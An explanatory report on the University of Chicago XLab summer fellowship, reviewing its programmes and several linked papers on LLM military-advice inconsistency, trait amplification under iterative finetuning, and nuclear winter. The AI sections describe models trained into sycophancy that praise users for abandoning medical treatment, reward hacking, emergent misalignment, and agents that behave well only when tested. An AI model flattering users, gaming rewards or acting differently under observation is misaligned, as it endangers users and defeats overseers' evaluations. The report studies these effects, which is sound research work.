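# Research by the University of Chicago XLab Summer Research Fellows

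## What the fellowship is and how to tell which work came from it

The Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, is a centre at the University of Chicago that studies threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The physicist Daniel Holz founded it. Each summer XLab runs the Summer Research Fellowship, a ten-week programme on the Chicago campus in which students do a research project with a mentor.

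The fellowship began in 2022, and Holz says more than 100 students have taken part, as *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026) reported in *Physics Today*. The calls for applications suggest a slightly lower total. XLab planned for 10 to 20 fellows in both 2023 and 2025, and for 15 to 20 in 2026. Five summers of 20 fellows would only just reach 100, so either some cohort was larger than planned or Holz's figure includes people from XLab's other activities. Either way, the fellowship should have produced dozens of projects, but only a few are easy to find.

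The fellowship started under another name, as a twelve-week summer programme on AI and biosecurity. The Chicago School of Existential Risk advertised it on the website of the university's effective altruism group (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). By the spring of 2023 the programme had its present name and length. Its main funders on record are the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy recommended $380,800 in 2025, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) lists $380,000 for XLab as a whole.

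### What fellows do and hand in

Every fellow gets an outside expert as mentor and regular help from XLab staff, but fellows have become more responsible for planning their own projects. In 2023 XLab told applicants that they did not need a worked-out proposal, because staff and their mentor would help them find a project and narrow its scope. By 2026 fellows had to choose their own question, argue for its importance and pick the methods. They also had to approach their own expert advisers, with some help from staff, and a research manager met them one-on-one through the summer. XLab stated explicitly that the fellowship was not a research assistantship.

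XLab also raised its entry requirements. The early calls welcomed any level of experience. In a testimonial XLab printed in the 2024 call, one 2023 fellow described arriving with plans to write a governance report because they lacked confidence, but ended up running a technical project. The 2026 call asked for real familiarity with the field, and XLab expected anyone proposing technical work to have finished ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, or something similar. Funding rose as well. A fellow in university housing got $7,000 in 2023 and $10,000 in 2026, and technical fellows could now draw on another $4,000 for computing.

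The 2023 call didn't specify a format for fellows' work. In 2024 XLab accepted literature reviews, white papers, or full papers and policy reports, depending on the fellow's experience. In 2026 it asked for "a significant written product", meaning a journal article, a workshop submission, a white paper or an equivalent, and no longer listed literature reviews.

A 2024 literature review is a finished project. None of these calls required fellows to publish anything, and a workshop submission still counts as a submission if the workshop rejects it. Someone who searches for a former fellow's paper and finds nothing therefore learns very little about how that summer went.

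### How the subject narrowed

AI was always a large part of the programme. In 2023 XLab wanted at least half the projects to be about AI safety or AI governance, and the rest to cover biosecurity, extreme climate change, nuclear safety and related policy. The 2024 call kept that breadth, and its ten examples of welcome work included the governance of computing power, Russian submarine upgrades, the cryptography of DNA screening and seaweed as food after a nuclear war.

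A year later the list of threats had hardly changed. *Call for Applications* (JoNeedsSleep, 2025), posted on the discussion site LessWrong that February, still listed natural and engineered pathogens alongside AI and nuclear weapons, as did the University of Chicago's own listing. *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, gives the subjects as AI safety, nuclear security or their intersection, and no longer includes pandemics or climate change.

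In its 2026 call, XLab argued that AI safety is young enough for a dedicated beginner to reach the edge of the literature in months, and that hardly anyone is fluent in both AI and nuclear security. Within nuclear security, it singled out the aftermath of a nuclear detonation, including nuclear winter and civil defence, as neglected. It gave no reason for dropping pathogens. Funding may have played a part. The 2025 funding came through a request for work that builds capacity to address risks from what Good Ventures called "transformative AI", whereas Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* (2023) lists the earlier grant under growing the effective altruism community. The changes in funding and topics coincided, but nobody at XLab has publicly connected them.

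One practical consequence is that a fellowship project on pandemics probably dates from 2025 or earlier.

### Where the work appears, and who has checked it

Fellows' work can appear on XLab's website, the preprint server arXiv, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, at academic workshops, or in journals. These venues differ a great deal in how much scrutiny a piece gets before publication.

A report on XLab's website gets whatever feedback the mentor and other fellows give, which can be substantial. In *Examining Temperature Fluctuations and Soot Deposition in Nuclear Winter*, Nguyen (2023) thanks a professor for guidance from the first ideas to the write-up, and other fellows for comments on the final report. But these people want the project to succeed, and no independent referee checks the report. On arXiv, moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like scholarship, but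 not whether it is right.

Most checking on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum happens after publication, when readers vote and comment. Zephaniah Roe, a Chicago researcher, points out in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* that this works only if outsiders study a paper closely enough to find its faults and the authors then accept the correction. Roe thinks the first condition is unrealistic and the second often is too.

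Workshops usually run alongside a large conference. They send papers to reviewers, but the reviews tend to be quick, and many workshops accept unfinished work. Journal referees have more time and can demand changes, but they seldom rerun the experiments, so acceptance by a journal is better evidence that a paper's reasoning is sound than that its numbers are correct.

The same work can also appear in more than one place. A preprint and its summary on LessWrong are one piece of research, so counting both would overstate the fellowship's output.

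### XLab's other programmes

It is hard to tell which work came from the Summer Research Fellowship, mainly because XLab also supports undergraduate and graduate research all year round, and there is a student AI safety group with its own fellowship, as Feder describes. Roe, Jack Sanderson, Julian Huang and Piyush Garodia have published as the UChicago XLab AI Security Team. In the post with that byline, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested an open model's safeguards.

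The Second Look Fellowship, which began in 2026, is the programme most easily confused with the fellowship. It also takes place in the summer, and XLab keeps an administrative mailing list for it. Its fellows repeat published AI safety experiments to find out whether the results hold, rather than pursuing their own questions. Roe, who set out to found the replication team, announced the two programmes together but distinguished the fellowship's new research from Second Look's replications of "load-bearing" papers.

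Roe's *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes writing the code from scratch, following the paper exactly, and comparing results. The replicators then check whether the claim survives a statistical test, whether it holds for more than one family of models, and whether the original authors compared their method with a fair baseline. If a result does not replicate, the replicators contact the original authors before writing it up, since the replicators may have made the mistake.

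Roe expected most papers to hold up with a minor flaw or two. One of the 2026 replications fits that forecast. It confirmed all three central claims of a paper about why small networks resembling image classifiers are easy to fool, but found that the released code lacked a setting described in the paper. Any overall failure rate from the programme will need careful interpretation, because one of Roe's criteria for choosing a paper is that it seems unlikely to replicate, which skews the sample towards weak results.

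One commenter on Roe's post questioned the need for this work, arguing that AI companies have good reason to test a safety technique before adopting it, so much of the replication may already happen in private. Roe doubted that it does, and added that private checks would not help researchers outside the companies. The second point seems right whether or not the companies run such checks.

### How to attribute a paper

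The first place to check is the acknowledgements, where authors normally thank a programme that paid for or housed their work. If the fellowship isn't mentioned there, the next place is the author's own website or CV, followed by XLab's lists of projects and fellows. A piece is documented fellowship work if there is a statement in any of these sources that it came out of the Summer Research Fellowship. Work by people who were active at XLab, but without such a statement, is XLab-linked and should not count towards the fellowship's record.

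A University of Chicago affiliation doesn't show that a paper came from the fellowship, because most people at the university have no connection with XLab, and those who do may belong to one of its other programmes. A paper without that affiliation could still be a fellow's work, since the fellowship takes students from other universities, who may well list their home institution on their papers. Dates are only a rough guide, because XLab lets some fellows continue as affiliates after the summer ends.

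The project lists would clear up most doubtful cases, and at least some of them have existed. The 2023 and 2025 calls each linked to details of the previous year's fellowship, and the 2024 call linked to the 2023 projects and fellows. Searches in December 2026 found no readable list for any year from 2022 to 2026, and XLab's home page and its pages for the 2024 and 2025 programmes would not open. The lists may still be online, and even one could change several verdicts.

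Four cases show how the procedure works without them.

Nguyen's report on nuclear winter is the easiest work to trace to the fellowship. XLab hosts it in a file whose name includes "XLabSRF23", and Nguyen thanks Holz and Zachary Rudolph for organising "this great fellowship". The acknowledgements don't give the fellowship's full name, but Rudolph was also the contact for applicants in the 2023 call, so there is little doubt which fellowship Nguyen means.

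In the next case, the evidence is the author's own word. A student with a research award from the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists a 2025 Summer Research Fellowship at XLab on a personal website, naming the adviser and a project on the security of multi-agent AI systems. The same site lists a talk on the subject at an XLab seminar that year. This is good evidence that the project took place, even though people do polish their CVs, because the fellowship entry is specific and would be easy to contradict. It doesn't show whether a finished paper exists.

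*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* is harder to attribute. In this preprint, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's traits grow stronger over successive rounds of training on model outputs, and found that they mostly do not. They list the University of Chicago as their affiliation and thank only the AI company Thinking Machines, for research credits. Three of them, Roe, Sanderson and Huang, also belong to the XLab AI Security Team, but being on that team does not make someone a fellow. Roe describes the paper simply as work with collaborators at the university, and it appeared in May 2026, a month before that year's fellows arrived. It could still have come from an earlier summer's fellowship, but nobody has said so.

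The last case is *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, which repeats a 2025 experiment on whether a language model can raise or lower the presence of a concept in its internal activity when told to think, or not to think, about it. The paper credits the Second Look Fellowship and names Yixiong Hao and Roe as supervisors. A reader who noticed only the words "fellowship", "summer" and "XLab" could mistake it for work from the Summer Research Fellowship.

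| Work | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's report on nuclear winter | XLab hosts it under a fellowship file name; the author thanks the fellowship's organisers | Documented fellowship work |
| A 2025 fellow's project on multi-agent AI security | The fellow's own site gives the programme, year and adviser | Documented fellowship work, on the author's word |
| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Roe and colleagues | University affiliation; three authors also in the XLab AI Security Team; no mention of the fellowship | XLab-linked work |
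| *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* | The authors credit the Second Look Fellowship | Second Look work, outside the Summer Research Fellowship |

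## AI safety research by fellows and students linked to XLab

Few technical AI safety projects have a documented link to the fellowship. One is the 2025 project on multi-agent AI security in critical infrastructure. Feder also mentions fellowship research on "situational awareness and deception in AI agents", but names no author or paper. An agent with situational awareness can tell what it is and what is happening around it, such as whether it is being tested, and a deceptive agent could use that knowledge to behave well only during tests. Searches in December 2026 found no paper on this topic that credits the fellowship, and no technical AI paper whose acknowledgements name it.

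Two XLab-linked papers are public in full, and they are much easier to judge.

### Military advice that changes from one answer to the next

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) is the more likely of the two papers to be fellowship work. It tests whether a language model gives the same military advice when asked the same question again. Aryan Shrivastava, then a Chicago student, had support from XLab and thanks "other research fellows" there in the acknowledgements, which suggests that Shrivastava was also a fellow. The paper came out about two months after the 2024 fellowship ended. But Shrivastava doesn't specify which XLab programme provided the support, so the paper stays in the XLab-linked category.

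Several countries' armed forces were already trying out language models as planning aids. Earlier wargame studies had made models choose from a fixed list of actions, which makes answers easy to compare but rules out most of what an adviser might say. Shrivastava and colleagues let the models write freely, so they needed a way to measure how much two responses differ in meaning.

They used BERTScore, in which a language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and combines the similarities into a single score. Subtracting that from 1 gives an inconsistency score, which is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret scores in between, they had GPT-4o mini answer a set of benchmark questions and then alter its answers.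 Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and rearranging the sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

In the wargame, the United States and China are close to conflict in the Taiwan Strait, and the model recommends a course of action to the American president. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times, and the team compared all 190 pairs of answers, repeating this process 20 times per model. All five models' answers varied much more than synonyms or rearrangement would explain. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models. Answers varied less when the story continued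 with an American ship misfiring and causing Chinese casualties, perhaps because a question about one incident has fewer reasonable answers.

Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The main experiment used the default of 1.0. Lowering it to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. The team then set the temperature to zero for the OpenAI models and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of these models, the rewording produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2. This is the paper's most practical result, because a military user can fix the temperature but can't make every officer phrase a question the same way.

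In the abstract, the authors go further and claim that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does for most of the models. The results support this only for larger prompt changes, which alter the crisis, the deciding country or the model's role, and only in comparison with some temperature settings. The authors assume that these altered scenarios call for the same decision, and list this as a limitation.

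A bigger problem is that two answers could score high even if they recommend much the same thing. The calibration changed either the words or the order of a text, whereas two answers written from scratch differ in both. One pair of GPT-4 answers printed in the paper scored 0.73, about twice the average for texts whose meaning the team had changed on purpose. Both answers recommend taking the dispute to the United Nations, holding talks with the opponent and strengthening the same task force's defences. They differ on other points, such as whether to withdraw a damaged destroyer or let crews use flares and sound cannons. Those differences could matter in a crisis, but 0.73 makes the two answers look further apart than they are. The team also read responses and found real disagreements, which is better evidence than the score.

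The study doesn't measure how much human advisers would vary on the same question, so it can't show that models vary more. It also covers only one type of conflict, and the models it tested are now at least two years old. Shrivastava lists the paper at two December 2024 workshops, one on socially responsible language modelling at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and one on military AI at the Mila institute in Montreal.

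### Whether a model's traits grow as it trains its successors

Shrivastava also co-wrote *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven others. It is the XLab-linked paper with the fullest public account, but no source found links it to the fellowship. Roe, its first author, recommended the fellowship to applicants in *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* (2026) but had no direct part in running it. The last author, Ari Holtzman, advises Shrivastava in a different Chicago group, the Conceptualization Lab, so the project may well have started there.

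AI systems write a growing share of the text on the internet, and developers also train new models on text from older ones. If a model flatters its users a little, its successor might learn to flatter them a little more, and so on with each generation. Wang and colleagues had reported in 2025 that political bias can grow this way in GPT-2, a small and old model. Roe and colleagues wanted to know whether the same happens with other traits, newer models and other kinds of training.

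They tested seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and gushing tone
- misalignment, which in the chat experiments meant giving risky financial advice
- hopelessness
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy, or flattering agreement
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misanthropy

All the experiments use finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of data. The basic loop has four steps:

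1. Finetune an initial model on a small set of AI-written examples that display one trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Give the seed model open-ended prompts and collect what it writes.
3. Finetune a fresh copy of the initial model on that text.
4. Collect text from the new model, train another fresh copy on it, and repeat.

Each new model starts from the same point, so a trait can reach it only through the text. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, and the title means that further rounds of this loop mostly don't strengthen a trait.

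The team ran the loop with different kinds of training. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to chat prompts, many of them requests for everyday advice. Synthetic document finetuning replaces the chats with free-standing documents. The model freely continues a neutral opening line, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. This imitates, on a tiny scale, what happens when AI-written web pages end up in a later model's training data.

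Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called beta controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. In the main DPO experiment, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training was "continual", meaning that each cycle continued from the latest model instead of a fresh copy. This set-up represents a company that keeps updating one model on feedback from users who like its recent answers best.

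### What counts as amplification

GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and separately for coherence. A run counts as trait amplification if the model's trait score after the fourth cycle, or any later one, is at least 15 points above the seed model's.

In an invented example, a seed model scores 40 and the next five score 45, 50, 58, 57 and 41. The run counts because the fourth model scores 17 points above the seed, even though the fifth loses nearly all of that gain. The third model's 58 would not have been enough, since it came too early.

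The LessWrong summary describes the rise as "sustained" past the fourth cycle, but the formula doesn't require this. A brief spike is enough, so the test may count some runs in which the increase didn't last. It can also miss amplification, because a seed model that already scores above 85 has no room to rise by 15 points. The authors chose their seed sets so that some seed models would score above 80, and those runs had little or no chance of passing. A low count may therefore be partly due to high starting scores.

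### What happened to the traits

With synthetic documents, the team ran 270 trials on three of the traits and found amplification in 12, about 4%. Five involved bliss, five involved NVIDIA pessimism and two involved misalignment. Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the outcome. In the clearest examples, bliss and misalignment grew when each model learned from 30 documents, but stayed the same or weakened when it learned from 50.

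Supervised finetuning was just as sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew when the team used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets gave steadier results, and with enough examples, bliss stayed at roughly its original strength for at least 20 cycles. The team considers this good news, since each generation is at worst about as bad as the one before. But a harmful trait can also survive 20 rounds of training on fresh copies of a model that never had it, and a developer would still have to find and remove it.

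The team then reran the supervised cases that had amplified, using the same seed model and settings but new random numbers. In the main examples, the lucky trait grew again in none of 10 reruns, and sycophancy grew again in 5 of 10. Across all the reruns, 43 of 170 amplified. When the team also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did.

Amplification was less uniformly fragile than these totals suggest. Hopelessness grew again in 36 of its 60 reruns, while the other traits did so in only 7 of 110. An appendix gives a simple explanation for the near-zero result with retrained seed models. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples moved the seed model from barely showing the trait to showing it clearly. Training so close to that threshold often failed to instil the trait the second time, leaving nothing to amplify. The 1 in 170 therefore partly reflects how hard it is to recreate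 a seed model with very few examples, and is little reassurance for a developer whose model already has a trait.

Continual DPO was the exception, with bliss and the lucky trait growing across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. The LessWrong summary lists sycophancy among the traits that grew under DPO, but the paper reports DPO experiments only on the other four. The discrepancy matters because sycophancy seems to be the trait users are most likely to reward.

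When each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, amplification mostly vanished. It appeared only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Continual training was not enough by itself, since a continual version of the document experiment produced no significant amplification. The growth seems to require both a preference for the latest model's answers and weights that carry over between cycles.

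The paper acknowledges that this isn't very surprising. Its DPO set-up rewards the model for moving away from its original behaviour and towards that of a model seeded with the trait, so the design nearly guarantees that the trait will grow. The experiment shows that such a preference can compound over several updates, but no users took part, so it doesn't show that real users have one.

### When a stronger trait makes a worse model

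Amplified models often became useless. In one supervised run, the lucky model reached almost the top trait score by producing little except luck-related emojis. Some hopeless models apologised in endless loops. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural safeguard, because a company is unlikely to release an incoherent model or train another one on its output.

This protection is incomplete, and it is weakest for traits that are both dangerous and pleasant to read. Under continual DPO, the judge's coherence scores usually stayed high while the trait grew, although the sentences became much shorter. An appendix describes a worse case from supervised finetuning, in which models with amplified sycophancy remained superficially fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. Their answers were repetitive, but a user who wanted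 approval might not mind.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Twelve questions per trait is a small sample, and a single AI judge may have consistent blind spots. The questions for NVIDIA pessimism were about things like career changes and road trips rather than NVIDIA, and the judge scored general caution, because the researchers thought the original belief was too narrow to survive many cycles. Five of the 12 document cases are therefore evidence about caution and provide little evidence about beliefs on a company's shares.

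The datasets were also tiny compared with those of a commercial developer, and the models came from only two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The seed examples were extreme, and the later training data contained only model-generated text. The paper defends these last two choices by saying that more realistic set-ups produced no amplification. It argues that if traits rarely grow under such favourable conditions, they should grow even less under ordinary ones.

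This is reasonable for the strength of the seed examples, but the paper's own results make it hard to say which conditions are favourable. Two extra seed examples turned growth into decay, and more data per cycle often had the same effect. Using 10 or 100 times as much data changed little, but full-scale pretraining uses far more than that. The finding that copying a model's outputs rarely amplifies a trait is solid for small finetuning runs but only suggestive for training a frontier model.

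*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from work at the UK AI Security Institute, gives another reason for caution. The paper covers methods that train a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, or across repeated samples. Developers like these methods because they need few human labels. Africa and Mani tried seven of them on 108 open models that had been finetuned to misbehave in controlled ways. The training amplified sycophancy, but it generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

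This doesn't contradict Roe and colleagues, who trained on a model's outputs without first making them more consistent. Africa and Mani suspect that their labelling step, which shifts the distribution of the training data, is the main cause of the effects they saw. Still, their result weakens any general assurance that models can safely learn from their own outputs. A developer could choose consistency training for unrelated reasons and end up with a more sycophantic model, even if no user preferred flattery. Both papers suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the trait and the training method, so a safety result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

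### The proposed defence and the response so far

Roe and colleagues propose limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another, since restarting from the initial model removed nearly all the amplification. But in the LessWrong summary, they doubt that developers would restart every time, because that would lose the improvements from earlier rounds. This objection is strong because those improvements are the reason to keep updating a model.

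The paper's other advice looks easier to follow. It recommends that developers who keep training on user feedback track traits that people tend to rate highly but that make a model worse, such as exaggerated cheerfulness or too much hedging. It also suggests alternating DPO with supervised finetuning on a fixed, curated dataset, which might pull the model back before a trait builds up. The paper doesn't test this method. Testing it would be a natural follow-up, since the method might let a company keep its improvements.

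The preprint has been public since May 2026. Searches in December 2026 found no paper that cites it or repeats its experiments, and no reader comments on the LessWrong summary. They also found no independent assessment of the military simulation paper. Such searches can easily miss citations, especially to a recent preprint.

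## Research on nuclear war, pandemics and AI policy

Nguyen's 2023 report on nuclear winter is the only complete fellowship research found outside AI. XLab has also announced a project on countering a nuclear winter, and Feder mentions fellowship research on Iran and on wastewater, but searches found no reports from these projects.

### How burning cities could cool the planet

The fires started by a nuclear explosion over a city affect the climate more than the blast does. They can release about 100 times as much energy as the bomb, according to Futurum's *Fire and ice*, a feature on the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon's research. Burning buildings and fuel give off black soot, which absorbs sunlight and heats the smoke, making it rise further.

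Rain soon washes out soot that stays low in the atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight, leaving the surface darker and colder. A nuclear winter therefore depends on how much soot the fires produce and how much of it reaches the stratosphere.

### What Nguyen calculated

Nguyen wanted to know how quickly temperatures would fall in different places and when the soot would come back down. Most earlier research had dealt with climate and farming, and Nguyen thought it had neglected the effects of sudden cold and fallout on people's health.

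Nguyen analysed existing climate simulations. The main ones, which Coupe and colleagues published in 2019, simulate a war between the United States and Russia in two climate models, WACCM-4 and GISS ModelE. In both, 150 teragrams (150 million tonnes) of soot enters the atmosphere in mid-May. To study how soot settles after a smaller war, Nguyen also used simulations by Coupe and Robock of a war between India and Pakistan, with 5 to 46.8 teragrams of soot.

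For the temperature analysis, Nguyen compared each model's simulation of the war with its simulations without the war. The two should match in the months before the war. In those months, their global temperatures differed by only 0.06°C in WACCM-4 but by 0.5°C in GISS ModelE, so small temperature changes in GISS ModelE are weak evidence of an effect from the war.

In both models, the Northern Hemisphere cooled rapidly. Within a month, monthly average temperatures had fallen by as much as 30°C in some areas. Australia was 4.7°C colder than normal by the third month in WACCM-4. New Zealand cooled by only about 0.5°C in the first four months, then reached 2.2°C below normal in the sixth.

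Nguyen suggests that this contrast may arise because Australia's dry air lets heat escape easily and because the soot was at first thicker over the subtropics than over New Zealand's latitudes. The ocean may be a simpler explanation, since it cools slowly and surrounds New Zealand's much smaller land area. Nguyen found that coastal parts of Australia cooled less than the interior, which fits the ocean explanation at least as well as the dry-air one.

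Earlier research had identified both countries as possible refuges in a nuclear winter, and Nguyen recommends a survival plan that allows for their different climates. This is sensible, but the data are too coarse to build a national plan on. Each cell is roughly 200 kilometres across at New Zealand's latitude, so about six cells cover the whole country.

Nguyen's most alarming figures come from other researchers. Coupe and colleagues found that the world would still be about 5°C colder five years after a war between the United States and Russia. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve within two years of such a war, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Nguyen also relies on a 2009 study for the claim that one extremely cold day in a month can raise death rates by a cumulative 10%. Nguyen's own contributions are the regional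 temperature comparison and the analysis of when soot reaches the ground.

### When the soot comes down

Nguyen used the amount of soot in the air near the ground as a stand-in for how much was settling. The WACCM-4 data include soot amounts only at certain heights, so Nguyen estimated the ground-level amount by fitting a curve to the nearest values.

The estimates rise and fall over a 12-month cycle, and Nguyen found that soot settles mostly in winter in each hemisphere. In the north, the amount near the ground peaked 5 months after the war, and in the south it peaked after 36 months. Counting from mid-May, those peaks fall in about October and May, which are autumn months in their hemispheres, so winter is only a rough guide to the worst months.

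Nguyen suggests that cold air does less to hold soot up, and that seasonal winds carry it towards the poles and across the equator. The report's evidence for the winds is a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between north-south winds at the equator and soot in the nearby tropics. This is weak evidence because two things that both follow the seasons often correlate even if neither causes the other.

The report's conclusion about air pollution has a more serious problem. Nguyen converted the soot over India and Pakistan into micrograms per cubic metre and compared it with American limits on fine particles. For the war between the United States and Russia, the highest monthly average was 7.94, just below the annual limit of 9 to 10 that US regulators were then proposing. Nguyen concludes that soot wouldn't exceed the limit in places far from the explosions.

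However, according to a caption, the graph shows the values for this war divided by 10. Nguyen doesn't make clear whether 7.94 is the true value or was read off the graph. If it came from the graph, the true peak is about 79, more than twice the *daily* limit of 35, and the conclusion is wrong. Even if 7.94 is correct, it includes only soot from the war, not pollution already in the air.

Nguyen also worried that caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, could get into drinking water, livestock and people's lungs. If it came down with the soot, authorities might restrict outdoor travel in the months when most soot settles. But the simulations don't track radioactive material, and Nguyen says the report can't estimate the danger. Radiation may not peak in the same months as soot, since radioactive material decays and may not travel with the soot at all. Nguyen proposes future work on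 how soot and radiation are related, which would have to be done before authorities set any travel rules.

### Would that much soot reach the stratosphere?

Nguyen's temperature results all assume 150 million tonnes of soot in the air. Scientists disagree about whether a war would put anything like that much into the stratosphere, but Nguyen doesn't discuss this. The report cites a 2018 paper led by Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, but only as an example of how researchers estimate soot. That paper was part of the weapons laboratories' return to the debate, which Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* for the Arms Control Association.

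Ross, a historian, finds that the two sides divide largely by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would probably cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have argued that it probably wouldn't. Most studies find that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. The dispute is over whether a nuclear war would put that much soot there.

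In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's climate. Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore, replied that this was too uncertain to know. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in Teller's answer because they benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike credible. Ross also criticises the laboratories for working apart from civilian researchers, who have far fewer resources.

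These are good reasons to want independent checks on the laboratories' work, but the laboratories' motives aren't evidence of how high smoke rises. Some of Ross's evidence about motives is also thin. Ross reads a good deal into a rambling answer in which one Los Alamos scientist asked colleagues to be "very even handed" about the effects of nuclear weapons. Ross does accept that the civilian studies rest on assumptions of their own and that criticism of them can be legitimate.

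Congress called for an independent review in 2021. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. In the chain from explosion to famine, their committee found relatively greater uncertainty about the fires and their smoke, and about how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty also builds up from each step to the next, so a famine estimate is less certain than the temperature estimate behind it.

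The review can't confirm or refute Nguyen's numbers. The committee set out four war scenarios for other researchers to model, but the National Academies treated any analysis of their outcomes as beyond the study's scope. The study also left out radioactive fallout, so it doesn't help with Nguyen's question about radiation. The committee recommended that government agencies support projects that compare different models, which could show how much a result depends on the model used.

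The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the study under a contract. According to Ross, the committee mostly avoided favouring either side's studies, although a reader persuaded by Ross might distrust the report because of its funding. At the launch, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

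Scientists have watched the sun's heat lift smoke from forest fires into the stratosphere, according to Futurum. This is some direct evidence that smoke can climb as the theory requires. It is harder to estimate how much soot a burning city would send up, because that depends on what the city contains, how it burns and the weather that day. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study of nuclear war's effects in 2027.

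### Which of Nguyen's conclusions would survive

Nguyen's temperature figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is disputed. If the amount were far smaller, the cooling would be much milder, and so would the effects on crops and health. Nguyen had data for smaller amounts but used them only to study how soot settles, so the report doesn't show how much milder the cooling would be with less soot.

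The contrast between Australia and New Zealand might be more reliable. If the ocean is the main cause, New Zealand should cool more slowly than Australia after any sudden loss of sunlight. But Nguyen tested this only with 150 teragrams of soot, and the size of the gap would change with the amount.

The yearly settling cycle is the most robust result, because Nguyen found the same pattern between the first and fourth years in the simulations of smaller wars. But those simulations also begin with soot high in the atmosphere. If rain removed most of the soot within weeks, little would remain to settle in later years.

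Nguyen also suggests that the simulations of a war between India and Pakistan might indicate what would happen if Russia used tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine, reasoning that tactical weapons are closer to conventional ones in the size of the area they affect. This is the report's least convincing claim, because the climate effect comes from burning cities, and a few weapons used against troops in open country might burn very little.

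The report is known to have appeared only on XLab's website, and it is unclear whether anyone has cited it or used it in policy. It is still a useful guide to patterns in the simulations by Coupe and colleagues, provided the reader treats the 150 teragrams as an assumption and ignores the pollution figure until someone checks it against the data.

### Geoengineering against nuclear winter

XLab's Nuclear Winter Geoengineering Project addresses the possibility that nuclear winter would kill far more people than the explosions. In an undated notice for a student talk, the University of Chicago describes a team developing "candidate approaches" for use after a nuclear war. These are meant to reduce the soot in the stratosphere or change the radiation budget, the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space.

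The team is drawing on research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset carbon emissions. Many of the best-known geoengineering proposals would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but countering a nuclear winter would require warming it. The notice doesn't specify which techniques the team was considering or how they could be deployed after a nuclear war.

Several searches found no publication from the project. The notice calls the talk a student research presentation but doesn't mention the Summer Research Fellowship, so the project is linked to XLab but may not be fellowship research. Its value also depends on how much smoke would reach the stratosphere, which is disputed. If most of the smoke never got there, there would be little soot to remove.

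### Iran, wastewater and AI policy

Feder lists strategies for deterring an Iran capable of building nuclear weapons and ways of monitoring pandemics through wastewater among past fellowship topics, but gives no authors, titles or findings for either. A web search for each topic found no report, but the searches didn't cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, where a published wastewater paper would most likely appear. Feder also mentions research on the climate consequences of nuclear winter, which could well be Nguyen's report.

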